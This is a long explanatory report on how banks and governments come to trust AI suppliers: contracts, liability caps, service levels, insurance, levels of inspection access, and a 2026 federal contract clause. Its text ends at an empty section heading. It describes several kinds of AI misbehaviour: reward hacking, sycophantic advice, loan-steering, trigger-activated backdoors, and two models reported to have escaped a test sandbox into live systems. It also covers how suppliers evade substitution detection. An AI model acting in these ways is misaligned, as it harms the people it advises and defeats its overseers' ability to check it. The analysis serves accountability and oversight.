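# Contracts or inspection: how buyers and regulators come to trust AI suppliers

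## Promises and inspection: two ways to trust an AI supplier

An organisation that buys an AI model usually has to trust the supplier, because it did not observe the training, rarely sees the data, and tests only a small fraction of the situations that will arise in use. Contractual accountability and inspectability can both support that trust. Contractual accountability rests on the supplier's enforceable promises and on what the supplier must pay or lose if it breaks them. Inspectability is the degree to which someone other than the supplier can examine a product's inner parts and how the supplier made it.

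Companies and governments relied on both promises and inspection long before AI. AI adds alignment failures, which are hard to address with either. In an alignment failure, a model pursues or favours something its buyer or developer did not intend. This differs from an outage, a data leak or a copyright claim, because a model can steer borrowers towards the wrong loan without causing any of them.

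### A bank with two offers

A bank that wants a model to read loan files and draft answers to customers can rent a closed one. The bank uses the model only through the supplier's service, and the supplier keeps private the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. The bank knows what it sends and what comes back. It can claim only what the contract grants, which might be an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses from a named kind of claim) or credits for downtime under a service level agreement.

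The bank can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters but not the training data or training code. The bank can then run the model on its own machines, study the weights, and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. But if the model rejects good borrowers, the bank may have nobody to claim against. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that buyers who host such a model themselves may lack indemnities for copyright and for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. The model's licence mostly imposes duties on the bank, such as limits on commercial use or a ban on using the outputs to train a competing model. Alternatively, a hosting company can run the open model for the bank under a contract that promises support and security, though it may know no more than the bank does about how the developer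 trained the model.

Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told Mills (2026) in *Goldman AI chief* that the bank already uses some open models for commercial work, "mostly or exclusively" American ones. He would run almost any model behind four layers of protection: testing and certification, a secure environment to run it in, close monitoring of what agents may do, and controlled access to the bank's data. Only testing and certification give the bank evidence about the model itself. The other three layers confine the model in case it is already compromised, which limits the damage it could do. Closed models need confining too. *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a controlled cybersecurity test and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

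American bank regulators have not settled the choice between promises and inspection. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology. It still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design and development data, and to keep checking the model's results. But the guidance is unenforceable, and a footnote excludes generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covered generative systems in a framework for its examiners in November 2026, with vendor risk as one of sixteen components. That framework creates no enforceable requirements either, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the current official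 American term for AI). Neither document requires a bank to obtain a supplier's code or data. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, complains that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and cannot see into.

### Why the buyer is exposed

Economists have standard terms for this position. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) described a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more than the principal. He divided the resulting problems into hidden information and hidden action.

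Hidden information is something the agent has observed and the principal has not. An AI supplier, for example, knows what went into the training data and which internal tests the model failed, while a buyer may not. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to rely on AI systems of unknown quality. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure helped them avoid bad systems, but even with full disclosure they used AI less than they should have. The experiment modelled consumers and the quality of a system's work, so it is weak evidence about a bank's procurement team, or about flaws that the supplier has not found either.

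Hidden action is a choice that the principal cannot observe. Arrow noted that the result must also depend partly on chance, since otherwise the principal could infer the action from the result. Language models meet this condition because their answers vary from run to run, so a week of bad answers is weak evidence of what the supplier did. A supplier can exploit this by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model.

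Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show how an ordinary payment rule can reward exactly that. Suppose the client pays a fee *F* for a successful answer and leaves once it has one. The promised model succeeds with probability *p* and costs the supplier *c*_H per attempt; the cheap one succeeds with probability *q* and costs *c*_L. The supplier needs on average 1/*p* attempts with the promised model and 1/*q* with the cheap one, so it expects to earn

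*F* − *c*_H/*p* with the promised model, and *F* − *c*_L/*q* with the cheap one.

A supplier profits from cheating whenever the cheaper model's cost per success, *c*_L/*q*, is lower than the better model's, *c*_H/*p*. Velasevic and colleagues take figures from a public leaderboard of AI agents, on which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. Each success therefore cost about 44 with the better model and 16 with the cheaper one. The comparison does not depend on the fee, so a higher fee would not help. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails, because a client that walks away at the first failure owes nothing, and a supplier who foresees this has no reason to bear the cost of the better model.

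One proposed remedy ties payment to a running statistical test of whether the record of passes and failures looks like the promised model's. The required budget grows as the promised model and the one supplied become harder to tell apart. The contract also needs a quality signal from the answers, so a fault that doesn't affect that signal costs the supplier nothing.

A supplier can secretly substitute another model for the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined this problem for a user who can only send inputs and read outputs, and listed ways for a supplier to escape detection, such as mixing in the substitute at random or serving the real model whenever a request looks like a benchmark. Detection has improved since. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test that uses only the returned text. It first adjusts for legitimate differences in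 settings, which shift a whole batch of answers, and then counts the individual answers that remain improbable under the advertised model. With few queries, it catches a supplier that uses the substitute for only a small share of the traffic.

Substitution is a breach by the supplier and can happen without any alignment failure. It means that the model answering the customer is not the one that was tested. Test results can also stop applying without any cheating. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "configuration drift" for cases where the weights stay the same but the supplier changes the standing instructions, filters, tools or routing around them, so that an earlier test result no longer describes the product. A bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model decides when any of this changes.

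Better information would still leave the problem of writing the contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People can rarely write one. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Drafters cannot foresee everything, and trying to costs money. Courts cannot verify some facts at a reasonable cost. A party that privately knows of a missing contingency may keep quiet, because raising it would reveal information that lowers the value of the deal. A supplier that has seen its model misbehave in rare conditions has the same reason to keep quiet.

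The paper mainly argues that developers face the same difficulty with the model itself. They specify what they want through a reward function, the rule that scores behaviour in training, and it has gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such gaps routine and largely unavoidable. The bank is therefore exposed to gaps in both its contract with the supplier and the supplier's specification for the model, so the supplier can keep every promise and still deliver a model that does something neither side wanted.

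The parallel is imperfect because law and custom fill the gaps in a human contract. A buyer who orders peas, for example, is not taken to have agreed to rotten ones. A model has this background of law and custom only as far as its training provided it.

A bank could try to avoid the listing problem with one broad clause requiring the model to always act in line with the bank's instructions. But to enforce it, the bank would have to prove a breach, which means establishing what the model did and perhaps why. A promise also deters a supplier only as far as the supplier expects to pay for breaking it, which depends on someone detecting the fault. The contract therefore needs an inspector, both to detect faults and to help prove a breach.

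### Three kinds of alignment failure

Some failures are harder for an inspector to find than others. Open misbehaviour shows in ordinary use. If the bank's assistant praises whatever financial plan a customer proposes, because agreeable answers scored well in training, any customer or clerk who reads the conversation can notice this without special access.

Cheating on tasks is harder to see because the measure of success looks fine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game in 2016, with points as the reward. It learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. The score looked good, but anyone watching the boat would have seen the problem at once. This is a problem for pay-for-performance contracts, which would pay the supplier according to the score.

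Hidden conditional behaviour appears only when some trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound software except when the code belongs to one particular company, in which case it leaves an exploitable flaw. Such behaviour is a backdoor if somebody planted it, but training could also produce something like it by accident. Ordinary testing will probably miss a rare trigger. If one input in a million sets the behaviour off, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of triggering it, and would still have to recognise it.

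### Levels of access

Inspection comes in degrees, and the table puts them in order of depth.

| Level | What the examiner has | What can still escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises only | The supplier's word and a right to claim | Anything that no one has yet noticed |
| Documents | Policies, test reports, certificates (a third party's statement that the supplier meets a standard), attestations (the supplier's own signed statement) | Gaps between the paperwork and the practice |
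| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Behaviour whose trigger no tester tries |
| White-box access | The ability to read and alter the weights and the model's internal activity | The origin of a behaviour, and whatever present methods cannot find in the weights |
| Training data and staff | The material that shaped the model, and the people who made the decisions | Skilful concealment by those who control what the examiner sees |

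In practice, examiners often skip a level of access. A customer of a closed model typically has black-box access and some documents. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but no training data and no staff to interview. A fully open model makes its architecture, weights, code and training data public, but still provides no staff to interview. An outside auditor may have access to staff and data but less access to the model itself. Brundage and colleagues sketch a moderate level of assurance at which auditors interview employees and see part of the training data but have only partial access to the model's internals.

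Who gets to inspect also matters. In public inspection, the developer publishes the material and anyone can examine it, repeat someone else's test and dispute the result. But nobody has to, and a published model can go months without being examined by a competent outsider. In confidential inspection, a chosen examiner sees private material under a non-disclosure agreement, and outsiders receive the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier developers need confidential inspection because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They acknowledge that it is currently weak, because developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A bank that relies on the resulting report is trusting the examiner instead of the supplier, and depends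 on what the contract allowed the examiner to see.

### Four questions for every case

Headlines often don't make clear whether a contract or an inspection was responsible for the outcome of a case, but four questions help to separate them. The first is who noticed the fault: the supplier, the buyer, a paid auditor or a stranger. The second is how long that took, counting from when the fault entered the product, which can be well before the first complaint. The third is what access the finding needed, which can be much less than the finder had. An auditor who holds the model's weights, for example, may catch a fault by simply talking to the model. The fourth is what followed, since a repair, a payment and the loss of a contract are separate outcomes. A supplier can fix a fault within days and owe nothing, and a buyer can collect damages but keep running the faulty model because it has no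 replacement.

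## Commercial AI contracts: indemnities, liability caps, service levels and insurance

Suppose the bank rents a closed model for $200,000 a year to answer borrowers' questions. The model steers people towards more expensive loans than they need, because replies that led to a signed loan scored well in training. Refunds, a fine and lost customers cost the bank $10 million. The model hasn't crashed, leaked data or infringed a copyright. The business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish give a fair idea of how much of that $10 million the bank could recover.

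These are the terms a buyer gets without negotiating. A large bank will negotiate, and it could get a special promise about the model's behaviour written into the order form, which takes precedence over all the other documents in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. Such deals are private, but negotiations start from the published terms.

### What the indemnities cover

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic will defend a customer and pay the judgment if a third party alleges that the customer's paid use of the service, or its output, violates an intellectual property right. This includes claims about the data that Anthropic trained on. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's inputs, from changes to the output or from combining it with someone else's technology, or in a few other cases, such as using an output as a trademark.

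OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar promise, which does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use the citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. OpenAI does not indemnify customers for beta features. Google Cloud covers claims over both training data and generated output, but its list of covered models available through its programming interface includes only generally available versions. A bank that switches to a preview model may therefore lose the only indemnity it had.

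All three indemnities cover intellectual property because suppliers wanted to reassure business customers, who feared copyright claims over what the models wrote for them. Authors and publishers search datasets and outputs for their own work, and they sue. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle one such suit for $1.5 billion. A borrower who took a more expensive loan on the assistant's advice has no comparable way to find out that the advice was bad.

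Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the supplier. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement obliges the customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's application or to "Customer Content", which the agreement defines to include the model's output. If the borrowers sued both OpenAI and the bank, the bank would, on a plain reading of the text, have to cover OpenAI as well as itself. OpenAI's version for US federal agencies omits this duty. Anthropic's customers have a narrower duty, which covers claims about their own inputs and about forbidden uses. A version dated January 1, 2026 has since replaced OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in such terms, the new version keeps the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits.

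### What the suppliers warrant

A warranty is a promise that a product has a stated quality. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that signing does not break its corporate rules. It otherwise provides its service "as is", with no warranty that outputs are accurate or that the service suits any particular purpose. OpenAI also warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", meaning the documentation it publishes or gives the customer.

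That clause is the most likely to cover an alignment failure. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long statement of how its models should behave, and the bank could argue that an assistant that works against the people it advises does not conform to it. OpenAI could answer that the Model Spec describes an aim, that "Documentation" means technical manuals, and that the same agreement disclaims any guarantee that the service will meet the customer's expectations. Being open about faults helps the supplier here too, because developers publish system cards, which report a model's test results and known faults. If a system card says that a model occasionally deceives users, a model that does so arguably conforms to its documentation.

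Anthropic and OpenAI also leave much of the checking to the customer. Anthropic's customers must evaluate whether outputs suit their use and decide where a human should review them. OpenAI's terms on agents, which are systems that act as well as answer, make customers "responsible for actions they take" and require customers to supervise them. Its terms for financial products make the customer responsible for the decisions. This is reasonable for faults that a reviewer can see in an answer. But a bias towards more expensive loans may show only across thousands of conversations, because each recommendation may look sensible by itself.

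The same contracts restrict how customers can check the service. Both forbid reverse engineering, which OpenAI defines to include any attempt to discover the service's underlying components or algorithms. On written request, OpenAI will send a customer an independent auditor's report once a year, which the customer must keep confidential. The audit covers security policies and controls, so a bank could receive a clean report every year and learn nothing about the advice its borrowers are getting.

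### What the service level measures

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, last modified in May 2026, promises 99.5% uptime each month, which allows 216 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Google counts the service as down only when more than 5% of valid requests return a server error for at least five minutes. Customers who reserve capacity also get a speed target for certain models, such as 60 tokens (fragments of words) a second for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

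If uptime falls below 99.5%, the customer gets 10% of the month's bill as a credit against future bills. Below 99% the credit is 25%, and below 95% it is 50%, the maximum. The customer has to ask for the credit within 30 days and supply log files that show the outage. The bank pays $200,000 a year, or about $16,700 a month, so it would get a credit of about $4,200 for a month at 98% uptime. It would get no credit for wrong advice to borrowers if the assistant responded promptly and without server errors.

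The credits are the customer's only remedy for a missed service level. They do not bar a separate claim about the quality of the answers, but the agreement has no measure of quality to support one. A bank and a supplier could add such a measure, for example by agreeing that the supplier owes credits when too many sampled recommendations fail a review by independent loan officers. They would need someone to do the sampling. Velasevic and colleagues propose a statistical payment test based on a similar idea.

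### The cap

If the bank did prove a breach, two limits would reduce what it could recover. First, OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude indirect and consequential damages, including lost profits. That probably rules out compensation for the bank's lost customers, and whether it also rules out the refunds and the fine is open to dispute. Second, damages cannot exceed the fees for the previous twelve months, which in this case were $200,000, only 2% of the bank's loss. In both contracts this cap covers nearly everything except the intellectual property indemnity, so the supplier's liability for copyright claims against its customers is uncapped.

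OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but their cap applies only as far as the law permits. California law, which governs those terms for most customers outside Europe, voids clauses that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. To recover more than either cap allows, the bank would have to show what people at the supplier knew, for instance that staff saw the loan-steering in tests and released the model anyway.

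The evidence for that is in the supplier's records. Both contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a claimant usually has less power to demand documents than in court. Arbitration is also usually private, so if a bank won its case, the supplier's other customers might not find out.

Suppliers have a decent argument for caps. A supplier charging $200,000 often cannot tell whether the customer uses the model to write birthday cards or to approve mortgages. The customer knows, and it can add human review or buy its own insurance. If suppliers had to cover every customer's worst loss, they would charge the birthday-card company for the mortgage lender's risk. The cap is therefore part of the price, and Anthropic's terms describe it as an essential part of the bargain. The argument works best for losses that a careful customer can prevent, and is much weaker for a fault that the customer cannot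 see.

### How typical these terms are

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack on Stanford Law School's website, compares AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent and use online. It relies on data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts.

| Term | AI contracts | SaaS contracts |
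| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights over customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Indemnifies the customer against third-party intellectual property claims | 33% | No figure given |

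The two 17% figures measure different promises, and they are a rough guide at best. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts or the date of the data, and describes the contracts only as a sampling, drawn from a platform that holds thousands of IT agreements. A compilation of contract statistics, stateofai.pages.dev, dates the figures to March 2025.

If the sample's figures are roughly right, the largest suppliers offer better terms than most. OpenAI gives the documentation warranty that 83% of the sample lacked. Anthropic commits to complying with the laws that apply to its service, and both companies give the intellectual property indemnity. Neither trains on business customers' data by default. The bank is probably worse off with a small vendor that has built a lending product on another company's model.

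### What a supplier can expect to pay

A simple model shows what these clauses do to a supplier's incentives. Let *H* be the harm from a failure and *C* the cap. Let *d* be the chance that somebody discovers the harm, and *a* the chance that the customer then proves it to be a breach. A supplier that has released a faulty model can expect to pay

expected payment = *d* × *a* × min(*H*, *C*),

where min(*H*, *C*) is the smaller of the harm and the cap. Take the bank's $10 million loss and $200,000 cap, and assume, purely for illustration, that *d* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.5.

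| Case | *d* | *C* | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard terms | 0.3 | $200,000 | $30,000 | 0.3% |
| Better detection | 0.9 | $200,000 | $90,000 | 0.9% |
| Higher cap | 0.3 | $10 million | $1.5 million | 15% |
| Both | 0.9 | $10 million | $4.5 million | 45% |

Suppose that $100,000 of extra testing would have removed the fault. A supplier that thinks only about damages would skip the testing under standard terms, even if detection tripled, but would pay for it if the cap rose. On these numbers the cap matters more than detection, but their effects multiply, so tripling *d* adds $60,000 to the expected payment under the low cap and $3 million under the high one. Better inspection can also raise *a*, because records and access to the model help to prove a breach.

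The formula leaves out the supplier's loss of customers. If *R* is the business that the supplier would lose when the fault became known, its expected loss is *d* × (*a* × min(*H*, *C*) + *R*). The liability cap does not limit *R*, and customers can leave without proving anything to an arbitrator. If *R* is $2 million, better detection alone raises the expected loss from $630,000 to $1.89 million, and the testing is worth paying for even under standard terms. This is probably the best reason to think that low caps do less harm than they appear to. It assumes that customers have a better alternative, and it depends on detection just as damages do.

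The formula also covers only one contract, but a supplier sells the same model to many customers. If one fault hits a thousand banks, an expected $30,000 per bank becomes $30 million in total. The claims may arrive together, because when one bank discovers the fault, it alerts the rest.

Raising the cap, *C*, could lower the chance of detection, *d*, because a supplier that tests its model thoroughly and keeps notes is producing the evidence that a claimant will need. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, showed in 1994 that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage them from monitoring employees, since monitoring makes the authorities more likely to learn of a crime. Higher caps could discourage testing and note-keeping in the same way, unless the contract or the law requires the supplier to keep records and disclose them.

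In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell examined when a society should rely on lawsuits after harm occurs and when it should rely on safety rules to prevent it. Lawsuits work well when private parties understand the risk better than the regulator does, and they have the further advantage that their running costs arise mostly when harm occurs. Safety rules work better when the injurer could not pay for the whole harm or would probably never face a claim.

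AI suppliers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability under Shavell's test. But hidden failures often don't lead to a lawsuit, and when they do, the liability cap keeps the payment small, which favours regulation. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together, and that looks right here.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell studied injurers whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. A firm in this position takes too little care and has little reason to insure, because it would never have to pay for losses beyond its assets. A liability cap puts even a rich supplier in a similar position by contract. For a poor supplier, raising the cap achieves less than the table suggests, because the last term of the formula becomes min(*H*, *C*, *A*), where *A* is what the firm owns. In the bank's case, a start-up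 with $1 million that accepts a $10 million cap expects to pay $150,000, a tenth of what a solvent supplier would expect to pay.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

No large public case has yet tested one of these caps against an alignment failure. The closest example is an ordinary software fault. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta estimated the damage at $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Gizmodo.

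The failure was easy to detect because the screens went blue, and CrowdStrike acknowledged that its update was the cause. Delta therefore started with *d* at 1, about as favourable a position as a customer can hope for.

Delta's contract with CrowdStrike was less favourable. CrowdStrike's lawyer wrote to Delta's lawyer in August 2024 that it limited any liability to the single-digit millions. If that limit holds, Delta can recover less than 2% of its loss, about the same proportion as the imaginary bank. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told the trade magazine Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, leaving a plaintiff with "a nominal victory in court".

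Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. It put its losses at over $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, and built much of the case on gross negligence, which courts often refuse to let a contract excuse. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike "circumvented the very testing and certification processes it advertised", according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. CrowdStrike has said that the update passed its validation checks despite containing bad data. To win, Delta has to obtain CrowdStrike's testing records, so its claim depends on a form of inspection that a court supervises after the damage has happened.

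The companies also dispute causation. CRN reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's long recovery on its outdated IT systems and its refusal of help. Delta's chief executive complained that CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice, according to Fortune (2024). A bank that blamed a model for bad loans would face similar arguments about its staff and its instructions to the model.

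The latest reported ruling in the suit dates from May 16, 2025, when Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of it go forward. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) presented this as a win for Delta, which may now try to prove gross negligence. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* read it almost the other way: the judge threw out the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and the contract may still cap any damages. It adds that Georgia judges can dismiss a suit at this stage only if they are certain that it cannot succeed, so surviving the motion tells us little about Delta's chances. The decision settled what Delta may try to prove. It did not settle what CrowdStrike owes. (The US government's separate investigation of Delta's meltdown has closed, as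 iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports.)

United Airlines had insurance against the same outage. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports United's statement that seven of its cyber insurers paid their shares and one, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, alleging that United is trying to recover the same losses twice, according to Romero's *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (2026). Although that dispute is unresolved, United seems to have done better than Delta has from its lawsuit. A policyholder must show that its loss falls within the policy, which is usually easier than showing that a supplier was grossly negligent.

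### Insurers are starting to exclude AI

An AI buyer can insure itself, as United did. The supplier can also insure, and a small vendor may have little else to pay claims with. A start-up with $1 million of its own and a $9 million liability policy could pay a claim in full under a $10 million cap. If the policy excludes AI, the buyer could recover at most $1 million under the same contract.

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers treated losses involving it like any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a system trained on data that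 can create content or responses, including text, images and code. It applies to bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, prepared an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. These policies matter more to the bank than general liability, which mostly does not cover purely financial losses such as an overpriced loan. A bank that relies on a vendor's professional liability policy therefore needs to read its exclusions, because a certificate showing the policy's existence and limit may not mention them.

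Nobody yet knows how far the new wording reaches. Courts have often read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only some causal link. If an engineer used a chatbot to draft part of a design and the finished machine injures someone, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the manufacturer could blame a faulty bolt. Lyons expects new disputes over such questions. Until courts settle them, a supplier and its customers cannot be sure what the supplier's insurance would cover.

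Lyons considers the insurers' caution rational. AI can turn an isolated error into a systemic one. If a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes an entire defective run, the insurer faces thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers prefer risks that strike their customers independently, so that premiums from many customers can pay for the losses of a few. A model shared by a thousand banks could cause losses at all of them at once, and insurers have little loss history from which to set a price.

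### Do insurers inspect what they cover?

Insurance helps the victim collect compensation, but it can weaken the supplier's reason to take care, since the insurer pays. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging careless suppliers more or refusing to cover them, but it first has to find out which suppliers are careless. If insurers did this, they could carry out the inspections that most buyers cannot afford.

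The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is the best historical example of a company that sold inspection and insurance together. Businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut founded it in 1866, a year after boiler explosions on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company would cover it and returned regularly to look for corrosion, scale and faulty safety valves. The company spent a large part of its premiums on this work, because finding a cracked plate cost less than paying for a wrecked factory. The inspectors' findings contributed to standards for building boilers, and eventually to the national code that American engineers adopted in 1915.

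Hartford had two advantages that an AI insurer lacks. Its inspectors could climb into a cold boiler and tap the plates with a hammer, and they knew roughly what a bad plate sounded like. An insurer with access to a model's weights has no equally reliable sign of hidden behaviour to look for. Boilers also failed one at a time, whereas a fault the insurer misses in a model is present in every copy.

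Cyber insurance is a closer parallel, and its record is mixed. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined policies and application forms that American insurers had filed with state regulators. The questions on the forms focused more on the amount and sensitivity of the data a company held than on its technical systems. Insurers mostly took the customer's word for the answers.

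In 2022 Travelers, a large American insurer, went to court to cancel a policy it had sold to an electronics company, International Control Services. The company's application stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers concluded that the company used this only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation, which left it without cover. Travelers had inspected the company's security only after it had a claim to pay.

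Insurers became stricter after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. Many made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover. Some now inspect their customers' security from the outside, by scanning internet-facing systems, and warn customers about weak points.

Insurance has also made some cybersecurity failures harder to learn from. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), found that the lawyers insurers bring in after a breach often direct the technical investigation and discourage written reports, to keep damaging evidence out of later lawsuits. A similar practice in AI would make it harder to find out why a model failed.

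### Whether an AI insurance market can form

Optimists reply that insurance markets start with exclusions. Lyons recalls that twenty years ago insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking without mentioning it, added exclusions, and then sold dedicated cyber policies in a booming market. On this view, the January 2026 forms make way for policies that cover AI explicitly, with their own prices and conditions. A lack of loss history need not prevent insurance either. From 1957, American insurers pooled their money to cover nuclear power stations, although they had almost no accidents to learn from. They put up $60 million per reactor, and under the Price-Anderson Act the government guaranteed a further $500 million and limited total liability.

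Rune Kvist and colleagues go further in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025). They expect insurers, standards and audits to reinforce one another, because an insurer that has to pay for failures wants a standard that predicts them and audits to check that companies meet it. This mechanism did work for boilers. Kvist and a co-author have a commercial interest in the argument, since they founded a company that sells this combination, with a certificate called AIUC-1.

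Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers generally do less to prevent losses than the theory predicts. An insurer cannot stop its rivals from using the safety research it funds, and raising the price or excluding a risk is often cheaper than reducing it. Events in 2026 so far fit the second point rather well.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when results fall short of an agreed measure. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover to customers whose models it has assessed. It pays for certain losses if a model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. In both arrangements, someone with money at stake examines the product before it fails, which a standard supplier contract does not provide for.

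What they pay for still depends on how performance is measured. The bank's assistant steered borrowers to more expensive loans from its first day, so its performance never fell. If the agreed measure had been factual accuracy, the assistant might have scored very well, since every figure it quoted for those loans could have been correct.

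## The US government's 2026 contract clause for language models

The US government is a big enough customer to write its own terms. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, drafted a clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. Since October 19, 2026, GSA's contracting officers have had to include it in new contracts for these models. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the supplier.

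The clause gives agencies a contractual right to inspect language models. Suppliers must warn agencies about harmful changes to a model, and agencies may run their own tests on it and stop using it at any time. In effect, agencies get black-box access to the model and some documents.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers use a deviation's new wording at once and requires them to use it from the listed date. They may also add it to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier gets something in return. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation after a public comment period.

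### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GSA released its first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, during a public argument over what limits a supplier may place on the government's use of its product. The Pentagon had demanded to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", a demand that Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes as an ultimatum. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic replied that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, and that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

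Agencies can buy Claude through GSA again. In late October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that they would get 40% off usage fees with no minimum purchase, but the discount does not settle whether a supplier may restrict lawful military uses.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), sided with the Pentagon on that question. It would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models to comply. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* says some might trace parts of the draft to the quarrel with Anthropic, though the similar wording doesn't prove it.

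As part of alignment, developers train models to refuse some requests, but the draft treated many of these refusals as defects. It also required suppliers to report changes that weakened a model's guardrails.

### From the March draft to the October version

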